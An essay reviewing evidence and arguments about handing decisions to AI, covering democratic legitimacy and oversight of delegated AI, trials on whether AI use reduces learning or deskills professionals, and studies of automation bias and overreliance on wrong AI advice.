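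Aristotle gave one of the earliest replies in his *Politics*. He wrote that the person who lives in a house may judge it better than the builder, and a guest may judge a meal better than the cook. Citizens likewise know something about laws from living under them. Better AI weakens this reply, since a system that talked with millions of citizens every day might learn more about their lives than any legislature does.

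The philosopher David Estlund raises a different objection, which would apply even to an AI that knew everything. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines answering an expert who claims the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than you do may be worth listening to, but she has no right to lock your fridge. Superior judgement can be a good reason to grant someone authority, but it does not confer authority by itself.

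Estlund's objection does not rule out every restriction on individual choice. Dangerous drivers put other people at risk, so a legislature could reasonably ban human driving if machines were much safer. But citizens would have made that decision through their own institutions and could reverse it. This example does not settle whether people would still lose something under a wise and kind ruler.

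### When delegation could be legitimate

Democracies already give some important decisions to unelected experts. The Bank of England has set the United Kingdom's interest rates since the late 1990s. Parliament gave it that power by law, which provides a form of consent. The power is narrow, because the government sets the inflation target and the Bank decides only how to meet it. The governor answers questions from members of Parliament and has to write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Parliament can revoke the power by changing the law.

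An AI system could work under similar conditions, but each would be harder to meet.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) doubts that AI companies have any consent for what they are doing. Lovely describes their aim as replacing people with machines, and argues that nobody voted for this or would if given the chance. Millions of people have chosen to use chatbots for tasks such as writing emails, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to let AI run their government. Even a referendum could not fully justify handing government over to AI permanently, because it would bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

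Consent is more meaningful when the AI's role is narrow, because people can understand what they are agreeing to. The limits on that role also need active protection. A ministry that lets AI check benefit claims for errors may later let it decide the claims, without anyone voting on the change.

An AI cannot resign or pay compensation, so the law also has to make a person or organisation responsible for its mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when this fails. From 2015 an automated system spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year, which made many people with irregular work appear to have been overpaid. Recipients often had to prove that they owed nothing. The government did not accept that the method was unlawful until 2019, and later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

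Robodebt relied on simple averaging, which any accountant could have checked, yet stopping it took four years. Officials would find it harder to correct a system whose reasoning nobody could follow.

Suppose Parliament gave the Bank's job to a superintelligent AI. For two years inflation stays on target. In the third, the AI raises interest rates steeply and unemployment doubles. No economist can understand its explanation. It may have prevented a worse crisis or made a terrible mistake. Parliament can still legally remove the AI, but has no good way to tell whether it should. If members remove it whenever results look bad, they will sometimes do so when it was right, but if they always defer to it, their legal power gives them no real control.

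The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that this could happen across finance, politics and science. His biggest worry, Castro reports, is that within 20 years all humans "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". OpenAI's proposal at least addresses the problem, because its first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do.

People can sometimes check results without understanding the reasoning behind them. Parliament could run the AI alongside human officials for several years, or compare its advice with that of systems built by other companies. It could also make the AI's mandate expire unless members voted to renew it, so that they would have to look at its record even if nobody complained. These methods work best for decisions that are made often and have clear results. Parliament could learn a lot from 10,000 decisions about hospital appointments,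 but almost nothing from one decision to go to war. A second AI could check the first, but Parliament would then have to trust the second, and the two might share faults.

Even if Parliament could tell that the AI was failing, it could undo the delegation in practice only if it had people who could take over.

One safeguard would be to delegate only decisions that people can still check, but in some cases more people would die as a result. If a hospital could prevent 100 more deaths a year with a system that nobody understands, patients would have good reason to want it, and the hospital could keep counting deaths to see whether the system still worked. Governments have no comparable measure for most of what they do, so citizens might keep the right to take a decision back from an AI without knowing when to use it.

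## Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

People's ability to take decisions back from an AI depends partly on keeping their own skills. Trials suggest that AI often helps students learn when it explains things to them, but that they tend to learn less when it does the work for them. There is much less evidence on whether experienced people lose their skills when they use AI.

### Three effects that look alike

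Suppose an accounts office gives its staff a chatbot that writes spreadsheet formulas, and then the chatbot stops working. Everyone slows down. A trainee who joined last month gets stuck because she has never learned to write a formula. Her manager wrote them every day for years but has forgotten how.

The slowdown shows only that the tool was useful, but the trainee and her manager are both cases of deskilling.

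Researchers can measure the slowdown by comparing the same people with and without the tool. To find out whether AI stops people learning, they should randomly assign beginners to study with or without it, then test everyone without it, preferably some weeks later. Skill decay is the hardest to show, because researchers have to measure people's skill before the AI arrives and again after months of use. They also have to compare these people with similar people who never had the AI, to rule out other causes.

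In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 585 American adults worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that knew the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 71% right and the group without AI got 77%.

The session lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The AI group may have missed practice that the others had just had, or may have been less willing to work after getting instant answers. Pay did not depend on getting answers right, which made it easy to stop trying. In the first experiment, the AI group also skipped more problems. The second experiment corrected a flaw in how the researchers had excluded weak participants, and its difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

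### Do students learn less with AI?

The best summary so far is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). It covers 14 randomised trials in which students studied with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

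The results varied widely around the average. Dental students in Wuhan gained 0.67 standard deviations, while Turkish teenagers with an ordinary chatbot lost 0.19. The trials also provide little evidence about whether the effects last, since only one of the 14 separately tested what students remembered a week later.

Other reviews are harder to interpret. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies that reported a much larger benefit of 0.7 standard deviations. That meta-analysis was meant to study learning but measured academic performance, which can improve simply because the AI is helping. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming students and found an average gain of 0.14, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain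 of 0.47. The results may also depend on whether students could still use AI during the test.

Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half of them could use ChatGPT. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some of that gain may have come from cheating, because more students in the ChatGPT group broke the test rules.

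A week later, the students came back for a surprise second test, and nobody broke the rules. The AI group was still ahead, by 3.9 points. The p-value was 0.07, so a lasting benefit is likely but not certain.

Longer trials in schools have also found gains. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial of 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, some classes used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half their lessons, while the others carried on as usual. The classes with AI scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. Google's own researchers ran the trial, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In Nigeria, 759 secondary students took part in a trial of after-school English sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. Those who attended scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their regular school exam, though some of this gain may have come from the extra practice.

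AI tutoring can also compare well with good classroom teaching. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) warn at length about chatbots' effects on students, but they also cite a trial in which students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from active learning in class, and in less time.

### Two trials that found harm

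The Turkish trial took place in a large high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students, to one of three ways of practising maths. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without help.

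Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. But on the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, or about 27 marks out of 100 instead of 32. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented this harm, but students who had used it did only about as well as those without AI.

GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. But students did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was least reliable. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that students used it as a "crutch". The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Newer models rarely get school maths wrong, which makes them better tutors but also makes it more tempting to ask for the answer.

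Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. This supports one premise of the case against everyday delegation, that the harm is hard to notice. However, the exam came straight after practice, so the trial shows what students failed to learn in each lesson, not lasting damage to their ability.

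*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar result among working adults. The study came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 experienced Python programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

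The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this helped them learn.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial does not prove this, because the AI group was no slower and nobody lost a skill they already had. The AI group did learn less about one library, in a session of about an hour.

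### Time saved and time lost

Study time may explain part of the disagreement between trials. Contractor and Reyes gave all students the same 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, students who finish early can stop working instead of using the extra time to study.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who are less likely to use a chatbot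 on their own. Students did not get faster at word problems on supervised placement tests, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain the drop.

Students also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70% right, that would mean a fall to about 64%. But the estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

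On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which Rismanchian and colleagues think only AI can explain. The rise is strong evidence that students used AI during those tests, but weaker evidence about why they did worse under supervision, because a decline in reading skills could also make word problems harder. The two kinds of question had followed parallel trends before ChatGPT, which makes AI the more likely cause, but the researchers could not see who had used it. Several of them work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

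A trial that fixes study time can therefore find a benefit even if AI reduces learning overall. If AI helps a student learn 10% more per hour but leads her to study 27% less, she will learn about 20% less in total. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about their own result. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates scored equally well in exams. The losses were mostly among those who finished fastest.

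### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-debated study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared to show a deeper effect. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. For three sessions, 18 used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

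ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), they also remained less engaged when they later wrote without the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the paper that the study needed about 159 participants to detect effects reliably. They also point out that the brain measure counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have less brain activity. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the final session.

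The search-engine group gives another reason for doubt. If outside help builds up cognitive debt, people who used a search engine should have had more trouble quoting their essays than people who used no tools, but Stanković and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in the reported results.

Most of the study measured what people did while they had access to ChatGPT, and they unsurprisingly struggled to quote sentences they had not written. Only the fourth session tested what happened afterwards, with 18 people divided between two groups. The study is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes people worse at writing, and it does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain.

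### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients.

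Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After they had started using it, they found one in only 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Even a fall near the middle of that range would matter, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer.

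Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so busier clinics or different patients might explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors might instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully without it, in which case their old performance could return quickly. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025).

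Other evidence suggests that using AI in colonoscopy may not weaken doctors' skills. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". A trial that randomly assigned some clinics to use AI for a year, then tested every doctor without it, would provide much stronger evidence.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes the closest thing to such a trial, a three-month randomised experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

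Evidence from call centres is also reassuring. Yao reports that when an AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. Chess players also improved by training with computers, gaining roughly 11 rating points a year, although the very best players did not. But chess players practise against the computer, so this result may not apply to chatbots, which can do a task for people who would otherwise have practised it themselves.

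Trainees can lose chances to learn even if they never use the technology themselves. When hospitals introduced surgical robots, one expert at a console could do most of an operation, and Yao notes that trainees had less reason to take part. The approved ways of learning stopped working, though some trainees found other ways. Together, these studies give more reason to worry about beginners than about experts.

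### What protects learning

The clearest difference between harmful and harmless use is whether people ask for answers or explanations. Among the fraction-solvers, those who said they had used AI mainly to get answers went on to solve 65% of problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. Shen and Tamkin found that four programmers who just pasted in the AI's code averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These two groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious participants may have learned more anyway.

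Trials that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, later test scores improved with measures such as giving hints instead of answers, providing a structured set of prompts, or requiring people to take notes. A fifth tested a specially designed tutor, which did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on using AI well led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores, which suggests that advice alone may not be enough.

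Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain why the type of use matters. A student learns by researching a topic and by writing about it. If *r* is the effort she puts into research, *w* is the effort she puts into writing, and each unit of effort normally adds one unit of knowledge, her total knowledge *K* is:

*K* = (1 + τ)*r* + *w*

τ (tau) is the extra knowledge she gets from each unit of research when AI explains things to her. She chooses how hard to work by weighing the effort against what she learns and the quality of her essay. The table shows what she would choose if τ is 0.5 with AI and every other value in the model is 1.

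| How she works | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, she writes the essay | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

When AI writes the essay, a student can hand in a good one without understanding the topic, so she puts less effort into research and writing. She ends up knowing less than she would without AI, even though its explanations are just as good. The numbers are only illustrative, but in the model, delegation becomes more attractive as AI gets better at writing essays. This matters because many of these trials used GPT-4 or similar models. Shen and Tamkin suspect that coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, would reduce learning more than the chat assistant they tested.

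The Middlebury results fit the model. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. Only about half a dozen students used it only this way, so their results are very uncertain.

Teachers often recommend attempting a problem before asking for help, and there are good reasons to expect this to work. Favero and colleagues describe research on "desirable difficulties", such as having to recall something from memory, which slow people down at first but help them remember it later. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also learned by dealing with their own errors. However, Contractor and Reyes describe a trial that found no advantage in making students wait. Economics students in Berlin who could use an AI tutor from the start gained 0.34 standard deviations over students with only a textbook. Those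 who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13, which could have been chance. The trial suggests that delaying help is not enough by itself, but it doesn't refute the teachers' advice, because reading is easier than attempting a problem.

Tests without AI can give people a reason to learn. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, and looked for habits that suggest AI use, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users with no record at either of two elite contests that ban AI, stronger signs of these habits went with slightly slower improvement. Among recent entrants who had reached one of those contests, a shift towards the habits went with, if anything, better scores. Yao suggests that the contests let in people who had used AI to learn and kept out those who had used it to avoid learning. But Yao could not observe AI use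 directly, and people who are getting better also solve more problems on the first attempt.

The prospect of a test doesn't always stop students from relying on AI. In the Turkish trial, many students asked it for the answers even though they knew they would take an exam without it that counted towards their grades. A test works better as an incentive if students find out early that they are learning less than they think. A teacher could give a short test without AI after the first week, while students can still change how they use AI.

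### If the tool is always there

The strongest objection is that losing a skill does no harm if the tool is always available. The accounts manager who has forgotten how to write formulas may never need to write one again. The objection is right about many skills, leaving aside whether exercising a skill is valuable in itself. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because they expect details such as syntax to matter less as AI improves.

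Losing skill matters when the AI is unavailable, but the harm can be small. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, its AI is unavailable for 20 of them, and the share of patients in whom its doctors find adenomas without AI has fallen by six percentage points. In those 20 procedures, they would miss adenomas in about one extra patient a year. If the AI raised detection by five points in the other 980, doctors would find adenomas in 49 more patients. On these assumptions, patients are much better off with the AI despite the loss of skill.

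Even a rarely used skill can be worth keeping when a single failure can be catastrophic. An airline pilot may need to take over from the autopilot only once in a career, but hundreds of lives could depend on it. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they would keep their skills.

Unfamiliar cases can be harder to handle than outages, because the tool still gives an answer. Yao cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve a problem that was beyond its abilities. Newer models can solve many problems that GPT-4 could not, but users may still find it hard to tell when a problem is beyond a model's abilities.

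Shen and Tamkin's result is also worrying for anyone who has to check an AI's work, because the AI group trailed the others most at finding errors. But no existing study directly tests the most important version of this concern, which is that using AI makes people worse at checking new claims later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews gave people a delayed test of this skill after a period of using AI.

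Better AI also makes human checking less valuable. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 5% of cases and a skilled person catches four out of five of them, leaving mistakes in 1% of cases. If a newer AI makes mistakes in only 0.5% of cases, fewer will get through even if nobody checks. Having the skilled person check as well would reduce the figure to 0.1%. Whether that justifies keeping her in practice depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are. It would rarely do so for spreadsheet formulas, but could easily do so for cancer diagnoses or the software that controls a power station.

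## Do people follow AI when it is wrong?

A skilled person who checks an AI's work makes that work safer only if she disagrees with the AI when it is wrong. In experiments, people accept many wrong answers and reject some right ones. How much harm this does depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had made up. They also used language models to sort 1,339 reported AI incidents, and found that overreliance made up a fairly steady share of incidents over the past decade. But a database of failures leaves out cases where people were right to follow the AI, so it can't show how well people judge which AI answers to accept.

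### How researchers measure it

Suppose a pharmacist has to say whether two drugs are safe to take together. She answers alone, sees an AI's advice and then answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if her first answer matched the advice, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI. If she and the AI disagreed, one of them is right, and she either keeps her answer or switches. The table shows what she might do in 100 disagreements.

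| | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (60 cases) | 45 | 15 (underreliance) |
| AI wrong (40 cases) | 10 (overreliance) | 30 |

Underreliance means rejecting advice that would have improved the answer. The pharmacist underrelies in 15 of the 60 cases where the AI is right and overrelies in 10 of the 40 where it is wrong, so both rates are 25%. Researchers need to measure both, because a pharmacist who ignored the AI would never overrely but would reject all 60 correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

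Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this method with 400 people and two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. GPT-4o gave the advice, which the researchers made sure was wrong about half the time. When ordinary advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% if it was wrong. They could barely tell right advice from wrong, although the questions were hard enough that people working alone got only 36% right.

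For estimates, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice. Bo and colleagues also asked people to guess how many beans were in a jar. Someone who first guesses 600, sees the AI suggest 800 and settles on 700 has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Overreliance rates from different studies are not always comparable. On a question with five options, a person and an AI can give different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts only switching away from a right answer. To measure switching, studies must have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Answering first makes people think, so overreliance may be higher among people who ask a chatbot straight away.

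The method works less well for conversations. A chatbot may argue for both sides, or influence how someone frames a problem long before she reaches a decision. Some questions, such as whether to leave a partner, may have no correct answer to compare with hers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at what happens to people afterwards, including whether they achieved their goals. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even in medicine, measures of reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject an AI's diagnosis but order a helpful test because of it.

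### From cockpits to mammograms

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the aircraft and was usually right. These participants missed problems that the computer failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

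Experts make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

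Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones. They do not measure how many errors the AI caused, because radiologists working alone would also have misread some mammograms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below that baseline, so the advice caused some of the mistakes.

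### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, think chatbots encourage something more general that they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which she hands over part of the work but keeps judging the result.

Their three experiments used seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

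In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%.

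The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. A more informative comparison is with people working alone, who got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so right advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14.

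People with the chatbot therefore averaged about 51% across both kinds of question, better than people did alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. On these figures, access would improve overall accuracy if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, and real chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles. The experiment is strong evidence that people miss an AI's errors, but it doesn't show that having a chatbot makes people less accurate overall.

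The chatbot made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate.

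The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per question. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question. On that question, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when it was correct, compared with 47% for people working alone with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they got 12% right.

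In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the chatbot.

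| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

But reward and feedback also made people much better at the question they answered without the chatbot. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy to about 19 points below that unaided level, compared with 12 points for people without reward or feedback. Each person answered only one question unaided, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be chance. Still, there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm when people were trying harder.

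Among all 1,372 people studied, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a two-minute intelligence test, were less likely to. People already had these traits before the study, so the results don't show that lowering someone's trust in AI would make them a better judge of it.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73% of cases, and Shaw and Nave counted all of these as "surrender". But surrender is a state of mind, and the experiments mostly recorded answers. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would also be counted, so some of the 73% were probably ordinary reasoning errors that the chatbot didn't correct.

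### Doctors who had learned to be careful

Training does not remove the problem. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. The other half received deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

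NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 28 points on each. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations.

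The trial had no group without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone. But doctors in the trial missed serious errors even though they had recently studied AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors, even though GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. The doctors could have improved much more by accepting more of its suggestions, although some may not have asked it useful questions.

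### When does human checking help?

Hospitals often plan to have a clinician review whatever an AI produces. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. Even a fairly good reviewer can make the results worse.

Suppose the pharmacist now checks doses that an AI recommends. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. When it is wrong, she notices with probability *d*, and having noticed, she finds the correct dose with probability *c*. When it is right, she changes the dose to a wrong one with probability *f*. She turns a wrong dose into a right one in a share (1 − *p*)*dc* of all cases, and a right dose into a wrong one in a share *pf*. Her checking reduces the number of mistakes only if:

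(1 − *p*)*dc* > *pf*

The table shows what this means for 1,000 doses if she notices half of the AI's mistakes and fixes 80% of those she notices.

| AI accuracy (*p*) | Wrong doses | Wrong doses she corrects | Right doses | Share of right doses she can spoil before her checking does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 80 | 800 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 | 950 | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 4 | 990 | 0.4% |

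Her skill is the same in every row. But as the AI improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers she could wrongly change, so she has to be much more careful about when she overrules it.

When people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment consulted the chatbot, they rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. Even if every rejected wrong answer had led them to the right one, they would have done better by always copying a fairly mediocre chatbot, as long as it was right more than about 73% of the time. With reward and feedback, the threshold rises to about 84%. These are rough estimates, since people might behave differently with a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

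A high overreliance rate therefore does not always indicate poor judgement. If the AI is more accurate than the pharmacist and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, her best policy is to accept them all. She will then follow all its mistakes, an overreliance rate of 100%, but her patients will still get more correct doses than if she had relied on her own judgement.

The mistakes that remain may also become harder to catch because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, more capable systems produce more convincing output. This is more a prediction than a measurement, but there are good reasons to expect it. Developers are likely to fix obvious mistakes first, and a pharmacist who has not seen an error for weeks may check less carefully. Some users already find errors hard to spot. Dagmar, a German lawyer whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, said that chatbots can present wrong results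 so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

Suppose that when the AI reaches 95% accuracy, the pharmacist notices only 20% of its mistakes instead of half. She then corrects eight wrong doses in 1,000, so her checking adds more errors than it removes if she changes more than about 0.8% of the right doses to wrong ones. Patients are still safer than before, because even without her checking the AI now makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 doses, whereas at 80% accuracy at least 120 remained after her corrections. As AI improves, it becomes more reasonable to defer to it in any particular case, but human review becomes less effective at catching the remaining mistakes.

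The inequality weights all mistakes equally, so it can understate the value of checking. If the AI is 95% accurate and correcting one of its mistakes prevents ten times as much harm as spoiling a right dose causes, the pharmacist could spoil up to 21% of right doses and still do more good than harm. The difference in harm might be that large if the mistakes she notices are mostly dangerous overdoses.

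She can also check only the doses that software marks as doubtful. Suppose it marks 100 of the 1,000 doses, including 30 of the 50 mistakes. The AI is right about only 70 of these 100 doses. If she again notices half of the mistakes and fixes 80% of those, she fixes 12, so her checking helps unless she wrongly changes more than 12 of the 70 correct doses, or about 17%. However, nobody checks the doses with the other 20 mistakes.

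### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

Having an AI explain its answers often does little to stop people from following wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. Links to sources seem to work better. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), links made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones, while explanations increased trust in both.

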